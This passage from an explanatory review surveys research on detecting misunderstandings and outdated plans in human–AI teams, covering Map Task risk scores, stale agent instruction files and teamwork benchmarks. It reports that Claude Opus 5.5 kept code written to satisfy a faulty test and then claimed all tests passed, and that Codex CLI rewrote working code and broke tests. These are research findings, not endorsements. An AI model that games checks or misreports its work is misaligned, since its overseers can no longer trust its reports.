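Uncertainty depends on how hesitantly the listener responds, and contradiction depends on whether anyone has objected or asked for clarification. Hazard depends on the difference between the maps. Conflict is highest when the two people have different landmarks in mind and neither realises it. The researchers chose the weights by hand.

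In the wheat-field example, the listener's confident "Right" gives 0.05 each for uncertainty and contradiction. The duplicated landmark gives 0.55 for hazard, and the unnoticed difference gives 0.95 for conflict, so the total is about 0.52, leaving out an adjustment for how much of the task remains. If the listener hesitated and asked which field the speaker meant, and both people realised there was a problem, the total would fall to about 0.45. The smoother conversation scores higher because nobody in it is about to correct the mistake.

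The system detected 45 of the 69 misunderstandings in the test recordings, a recall of 65%. Recall fell to 26% without the cases identified through people's beliefs about each other, but this drop may exaggerate the importance of those beliefs. The listener has misunderstood whenever the first two beliefs in the list differ, so a system that knew both could detect the misunderstanding from them alone. The other two beliefs show whether anyone has noticed it, which matters more for deciding whether to interrupt.

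### Does the risk score improve the interruptions?

Zhu and colleagues used the score to train a language model that could either answer its partner or intervene, for instance by asking for clarification. The model received the conversation and a summary of its own beliefs, but not its partner's map. The test used 278 moments from the recordings, 120 of which justified an intervention.

| Model | F1 |
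|---|---|
| Intervened every time | 0.603 |
| Untrained, given five random examples | 0.510 |
| Trained with the risk score (two versions) | 0.416 and 0.417 |
| Untrained | 0.410 |
| Trained by a standard method, without receiving the score | 0.344 |

The two models trained with the risk score did better than the one trained by the standard method, and their results were more consistent across repeated training runs. But they were barely better than the untrained model, and worse than that model when its instructions included five examples. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method mostly preserves a skill the model already had.

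The model with the highest F1 score, 0.60, was one whose training had gone wrong. It intervened every time, so it caught every problem but also interrupted all 158 exchanges in which nothing was wrong, giving it 100% recall and 43% precision. It scored well because problems were unusually common in this test, from which the researchers had removed some kinds of reference. In the full test recordings, only 9% of the 761 references were misunderstandings. Interrupting after every reference there would give an F1 of about 0.17 and require 11 questions for each real misunderstanding.

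### Evidence that arrives late

Zhu and colleagues first tried to infer people's beliefs from the conversation around each reference, but this did worse than always giving the same answer. They found that a misunderstanding often left no identifiable trace when it arose and became clear only after a repair, contradiction or task failure.

The listener with one wheat field says "Right" just as a listener who had understood would. Two minutes later, the speaker says the stream should now be on the left, and the listener replies that it is on the right. Someone reading the transcript can trace the problem back to the wheat field only after this exchange, because the word "Right" gave no sign of it.

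The researchers therefore let GPT-5 use later parts of the conversation to work out what people had believed earlier. That is reasonable for creating training data, but a live agent could not be expected to match the 65% recall. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated the risk score from completed recordings and have not tested it during a conversation.

This also makes detection delay harder to measure. In the example, the misunderstanding begins with the wheat field, but the first clear evidence, the remark about the stream, comes two minutes later. If an agent reacts within five seconds of that remark, its delay is five seconds measured from the evidence, or just over two minutes measured from the start of the misunderstanding. The longer figure shows how much time the pair lost, and the shorter one shows how well the agent used the available evidence.

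An agent that cannot detect a misunderstanding immediately may still know where one is likely. If it can see both maps, it can find every duplicated landmark before the task begins and ask, "Which wheat field?" as soon as someone mentions one. A team member with only one map cannot prepare this way. Kaminka and Tambe made a similar proposal for helicopter pilots, who would have to send a message wherever two plans looked the same to an observer.

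### What nobody said

Omissions are even harder to detect. If the captain never tells the robot about the west wing, the radio transcript contains no incorrect statement or ambiguous term for the agent to question. The agent can recognise the omission only if it knows that the robot should have been told.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models of that time were poor at identifying text that someone had removed from a document. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap, but a conversation has no placeholders for what people leave unsaid.

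The problem remained in August 2026, when Fox, Markham and colleagues published *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which tested language models that check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The models scored pairs of notes, one correct and the other identical except for a single error. They gave the faulty note a lower score 79–94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem.

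Breaking the task into smaller checks helped. The model first listed the facts the transcript established, then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the correct ones. A more cautious version flagged 25% and 3%, respectively. Both still missed most omissions, but the cautious version could name the missing fact, which would let an agent ask a specific question.

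A team agent could work from a similar list of what each role needs to know and check whether anyone had told each person the items on theirs. For the drone crews, the list would be short. The pilot needs the next waypoint and its limits, and the photographer needs to know when the target changes. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also infer omissions from what a person's role implies they should know.

The list depends on the plan, however. While the team is searching the east wing, the robot needs to know which east-wing rooms are clear. Once the team moves, the robot needs to know where the new entrance is. An agent whose plan model is out of date will still be checking for news of the east wing, so it could find everything on its list and not notice that nobody has said where the new entrance is.

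An agent that only listens will also raise false alarms. The firefighters learned of the move from the captain's wave, so nobody had to tell them over the radio. An agent that took the radio silence to mean they didn't know would warn them unnecessarily.

### When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question can repair a misunderstanding without the agent having to work out who is right. Whether to ask depends on how likely a misunderstanding is and how much time the question takes. Suppose a question takes a pair ten seconds and always clears up a misunderstanding that would otherwise waste two minutes. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a misunderstanding is above 10/120, or about 8%.

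The average reference in the Map Task test recordings, at 9%, would only just make asking worthwhile. The rate was about 5% in the recordings that Zhu and colleagues used for training, so asking every time would waste more time than it saved. An agent can ask without being sure there is a problem, but it needs some way to tell risky moments from ordinary ones.

Questions for a whole team take more time. On the synthetic meetings, 652 of IoA-Prober-8B's 1,336 questions were unproductive. In 234 of these cases, both people gave the same answer. The others repeated an earlier question, covered something already brought into the open in the meeting, or revealed a difference that did not matter. Since only about half the questions were useful, a team of five in which everyone answers every question would give about ten answers to find one disagreement. After a planning meeting, this might take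 a few minutes and prevent a week of wasted work, but it would take far too long in a burning building.

How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else they have to do. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied several agents that share one human supervisor. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the supervisor, or do work that does not depend on it. The model applies separate penalties for notifying the supervisor, for the time spent answering, and for each period in which a task remains unfinished.

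Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. By Bayes' rule, the next search's chance of success is 21% after one failure and 14% after two. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work to do may gain by asking earlier, because the person can answer while the agent does that work. The agent can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. But a question that the agent could have answered itself may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. The agents should therefore coordinate their questions instead of each considering only its own uncertainty. In 864 simulated cases, the researchers' method for coordinating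 questions reduced total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found that the value of a clarification depends on what information is missing and how far the task has progressed. Learning that the team has moved is much more useful to the hospital robot before it carries the stretchers to the east door than after somebody else has fetched them.

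These calculations assume that an agent knows what information it lacks. The overconfident robot at the east door does not, so it would need something other than its own uncertainty to prompt it to check, such as a rule to confirm the location whenever it does not hear all of the captain's order.

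## Language-model agents working from outdated team records

Language-model agents now do much of their work away from the team's conversations. An agent that writes code or prepares a report may start each job in a new session, with no memory of what the team agreed the day before. It gets the plan from files, such as project instructions, a specification ("spec") of what to build, or a list of goals. Together, these files serve as a written model of the team's plan. If the team changes its mind in a meeting and nobody updates the files, they still look correct, and the agent follows the old plan.

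### Instruction files that have gone stale

Software projects offer the clearest measurements, because researchers can compare a file with the code it describes. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), plain text files are the most common way to configure coding agents for a project, and often the only one. These files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, explain how to test the project, where its parts are and which conventions to follow.

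People often neglect the instruction files they write for coding agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories (shared stores of code and documents) in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since being added. In another survey, an automatic checker flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 public repositories.

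Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file specified one convention and the existing code followed another. They had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

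Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output to prevent text hidden in a web page from taking control of an agent. But a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" partly describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line, and it still ranks as an instruction after that description has become false.

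When the user's instructions included one extra sentence giving existing code precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team has just agreed on a new convention and written it down but not yet updated the code, the same sentence would make the agent keep the old convention.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied real outdated instructions from three active projects. They ran Claude Code on bug-fixing tasks 732 times, using two models, with each instruction left outdated, corrected or removed.

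| Outdated instruction | Runs in which the agent followed it |
|---|---|
| A command for running tests in a folder that has moved | 78 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component, with an old location | 55 of 80 |
| The location of a file that the bugs did not involve | 0 of 84 |

The old test command ran no tests, but this was easy to miss because agents usually passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and the system reported that the second program had succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its own repair ran no tests.

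The agents still fixed nearly every bug. In the 133 runs where they followed an outdated instruction, they found the right place 130 times, typically within two more steps. They told the user about the mismatch in only 21 of those runs, and they never corrected the file or suggested that anyone should. This was not disobedience, because their task was only to fix a bug, but it meant the next agent would start from the same error.

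A program can check for some kinds of outdated records before work begins. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a software project in which old documents misled agents at least twice. Once, a combat spec still referred to an abandoned way of storing characters' statistics, and an agent built the damage calculations on it. The paper includes a detector that runs at the start of each session and warns the agent if someone has changed the code without updating the matching spec. The detector works only when a change leaves a trace in the files, and a decision made in conversation may not leave one.

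### Three teams whose understanding drifted

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research study published in November, examined how people and agents lose track of each other during long projects. Their evidence comes from three settings:

- A small scientific team worked with biological data and kept its specs, notes and earlier work in a store called Common Context. The researchers followed four members from March to June 2026 through interviews, observed sessions and chat transcripts.
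- A machine-learning research team planned its work in quarterly objectives and two-week sprints. Seven members took part in a workshop and interviews between February and June.
- The authors recorded their own work from March to October in the Assembly, a repository that held their goals, specs, agent instructions and meeting transcripts.

The scientific team had an agent ask structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. In one session, three team members each gave a different answer to the same question, which exposed the difference while they could still discuss it. But much of the discussion around such sessions was never recorded in the prompt, the spec or anything else the agent could read, so the team could leave with a shared understanding that was missing from the agent's record.

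In the Assembly, agents consulted the written goals and specs first. These often stayed the same while people's intentions developed in meetings and through the work. The repository also held meeting transcripts, but there were 186 of them, and it lacked most of what people had worked out in sessions with agents. An agent could therefore faithfully follow a written goal after the team's intentions had changed, even if a transcript in the repository recorded the change. Lindley and colleagues report that repair of outdated intentions was notably absent.

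The machine-learning team had a similar problem, although it did not rely on a central record. Members said they believed they were pursuing the same objective while they differed over priorities, next steps or what would count as success. They often discovered these differences only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could keep up with.

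Lindley and colleagues summarise the pattern as a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. For example, when preparing for a meeting with an engineering group, their team agreed on the meeting's purpose and wrote it in a goal file (build). One agent helped turn the goal into a spec, and another turned the spec into a presentation (act). As people revise a presentation like this, its purpose may change from the one in the file (drift). Before anyone reuses the file, the team has to decide whether the goal still holds (rebuild).

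The stages can overlap, and drift is not always harmful. A biologist and a statistician may interpret a result differently and still work well together. Rebuilding is necessary when their interpretations would lead to incompatible actions.

### Checkpoints before costly actions

Checking every record before every action would take too long, so Lindley and colleagues propose checkpoints at "consequential moments". These are points at which an action depends on a record that may be out of date, and a mistake would be costly to undo or would spread to other people. They suggest three warning signs:

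- the action is hard to reverse;
- responsibility is passing from one person or agent to another;
- the action commits the team to one interpretation.

At such a moment, the system would ask a person to consider whether the goal is still current, what has changed since the team recorded a decision, and what evidence supports that decision. The hospital robot, for example, might confirm the location before taking the last stretchers to the east door, but not at every turn in the corridor. When work changes hands, or someone returns to it after a break, the system would also help the person taking it up recover the reasons behind earlier decisions.

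Nobody has tested the framework by placing these checkpoints in a new team's work and measuring the results. Lindley and colleagues drew it partly from the same cases they use to illustrate it, one of which was their own workplace. They did not count how often drift occurred or estimate how much harm it caused, so it is unknown whether the checkpoints would prevent enough mistakes to justify the interruptions.

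Researchers have tested narrower checks on teams made up only of programs. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a shipment from version 3 of a customer's requirements. The customer then cancels the order, which creates version 4. A second agent retrieves the latest requirements and the latest plan, but that plan is still based on version 3, and the agent ships the order anyway.

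An ordinary check compares the second agent's copy of the requirements with the current version. Both are version 4, so the check passes. Chen and colleagues' program, PlanFence, also looks up which version the plan used. If F is the version behind the plan, C the agent's copy and H the current version, PlanFence allows the action only when

F = C = H.

Here F is 3 while C and H are 4, so PlanFence requests a new plan. It blocks the action if a second check also fails.

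In 30 workflows with five agents each, the researchers changed a requirement after the agents had planned but before they acted. Agents with only the ordinary check acted on the outdated plan every time, while those with PlanFence completed all 30 workflows correctly. But PlanFence works only if someone records both the change and the link between the plan and the requirement. If the customer cancels by phone and nobody updates the file, all three versions match and the order still goes out.

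Another check compares two agents' descriptions of the situation when one hands work to the other. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired a planner, which set intermediate goals, with an actor, which carried them out. Both agents wrote their descriptions in a fixed format, and a program looked for contradictions. When it found one, the agents discussed it before continuing. In a set of simulated grid worlds, this raised one pair's success rate from 38.6% to 54.4%. Like the helicopter pilots' monitors, the method misses errors that both agents share.

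A check can also enforce an outdated plan. In *SEPM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a manager program compares each agent's goal and plan with a shared graph of the task and corrects agents that diverge. If people have changed the plan but the graph hasn't been updated, an agent that has noticed the change will appear to be at fault.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Claude Code reported the outdated conventions and followed them anyway, so detecting a mismatch does not guarantee a useful response. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting a mismatch from responding to it across a much wider range of problems. Its Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, published in November, has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, from sharing information to taking over someone else's work.

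Each task comes in three versions. In the first, the model works alone with all the facts. In the second, it joins a team in which nothing goes wrong. In the third, which is the actual test, a teammate creates a problem, such as by withholding a key fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. The researchers score a model only on tasks it can solve alone, so that a failure in the test reflects its teamwork rather than a lack of skill.

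The troublesome teammate follows a script with fixed lines and several branches. Other language models classify each message from the model being tested, for example as agreeing, objecting or hedging, and the classification determines the teammate's next line. Every tested model therefore faces the same problem, while the teammate still responds to what the model does. Other language models play the rest of the team, and code checks the final result.

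Wu and colleagues tested 18 models. Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning scored highest, at 82.2 out of 100. With their default settings, the models scored 20 to 47 points lower when a teammate caused a problem than when the team worked normally.

In 45% of the 5,094 failed test runs, the model had already recognised the problem. For the five frontier models, the share was 62%. This does not mean that frontier models are worse at acting on what they notice, because a model can have a higher share even if it fails less often both with and without recognising the problem. For example, one model might fail 50 of 100 tests, 20 of them after recognising the problem, while a better model fails 25, 15 of them after recognising it. The better model's share is 60%, compared with 40% for the other.

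The share also depends heavily on the kind of problem. It was between 61% and 88% in tasks that involved resisting unsafe pressure, reporting misconduct, handling conflict, keeping the team on track or taking over work. The problem in these tasks is often obvious, and responding to it is the hard part. In the conflict tasks, for example, models objected at least once in 86% of the runs in which they eventually gave in.

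The share was only 12% to 19% for sharing information, emotional intelligence and taking initiative. These tasks involve something that nobody points out, such as a fact whose importance a teammate hasn't grasped. An unannounced change of plan is more like these tasks than like an argument, so noticing it may be the main obstacle too.

In one of the initiative tasks, the model works in a purchasing team, and a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday. This makes an existing plan a bad one, because a colleague on leave has an approved order for £18,640 due to go out that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times and protected its own orders but never opened the queue.

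In another task, a colleague's surgery list put a patient with a latex allergy fourth, although the rules required him to go first. This time Opus found the mistake and Astra never opened the list. Both models could solve both tasks alone, so each missed a need it could have met.

In a closer study of six models, Wu and colleagues found that in 88 of the 91 runs where a model failed to take the initiative, it had never noticed the need to act. When models did notice, they acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet simulated workday, but in 72% when they had more work of their own. A busy agent may therefore be less likely to discover that a colleague's plan is out of date.

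In some tasks, the model took over from a weaker one that had cheated on a test or written a false record. Frontier models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 identified a faulty test, kept the line of code the earlier model had added to satisfy it, and reported that all the tests passed.

The benchmark is limited as evidence about human teams because the partners were scripts and other models, and no task directly tests an unannounced change of plan. The judges also inferred recognition only from the messages a model sent to its scripted teammate, so a model that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. The 45% recognition rate is therefore a minimum.

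### Changing the plan partway through

Other experiments in 2026 did change a goal during the task, usually with an explicit announcement. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user gave a model some requirements, replaced or withdrew several of them, and then asked for the result. Eight models fully solved 58–64% of 125 tasks when they received the final requirements directly, but only 18–26% in the version with the most changes.

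Conversation length explains little of this drop. On the same tasks, the average score was 0.78 for a single request, 0.73 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.47 for an equally long conversation with changes.

Zhang and colleagues also gave one model a correct list of the final requirements along with the conversation. This accurate record of the plan raised its score from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 it scored on a single request that left out the old requirements. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in agents that remember facts about a user. The agents often retrieved the updated information without acting on it, and the best model scored only 55.2%.

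In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents 60% of the way through tasks on simulated websites. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, completed about 55% of the tasks when the user added a requirement. Most of its successes came within ten actions of the interruption.

An agent may have to infer a change from its teammates' actions because no one announces it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, tested this in the cooking game Overcooked. Each agent worked with a program that could switch between jobs, such as washing and plating, without announcing it.

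BayesBeliefAgent estimates its partner's current job with Bayes' rule and checks how well that estimate explains each new action. Suppose it estimates with high confidence that its partner is washing dishes, and the partner starts chopping mushrooms. If chopping is very unlikely for someone washing dishes, the agent interrupts its own job and makes a new plan. It runs this check before updating its estimate, because the chopping would no longer be surprising once the estimate had shifted to cooking. To avoid reacting to noise, it interrupts itself only if its previous estimate was stable and confident and it has not just replanned.

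The researchers measured what they call the belief–action gap, the share of decisions in which an agent correctly identifies its partner's job but chooses or continues a job that does not complement the partner's. The table compares BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, a similar language-model agent that does not revise its beliefs in this way.

| Kitchen | Partner's job identified correctly (BayesBeliefAgent / ProAgent) | Belief–action gap (BayesBeliefAgent / ProAgent) |
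|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% / 78% | 20% / 41% |
| Ring | 71% / 71% | 28% / 38% |
| Forced coordination | 61% / 60% | 42% / 47% |

The two agents were about equally good at identifying the partner's job, so BayesBeliefAgent's advantage came from acting on that information. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, it replanned only twice per game but scored about the same as a version that replanned every ten steps, or 43 times per game.

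It helped least in the kitchen where neither cook could finish a dish alone, and agents trained specifically for the game still scored higher in most settings. Like the earlier plan recognisers, BayesBeliefAgent is limited to a fixed list, in its case a list of jobs. Goel and colleagues leave for future work the case of human partners who change strategy during a game.
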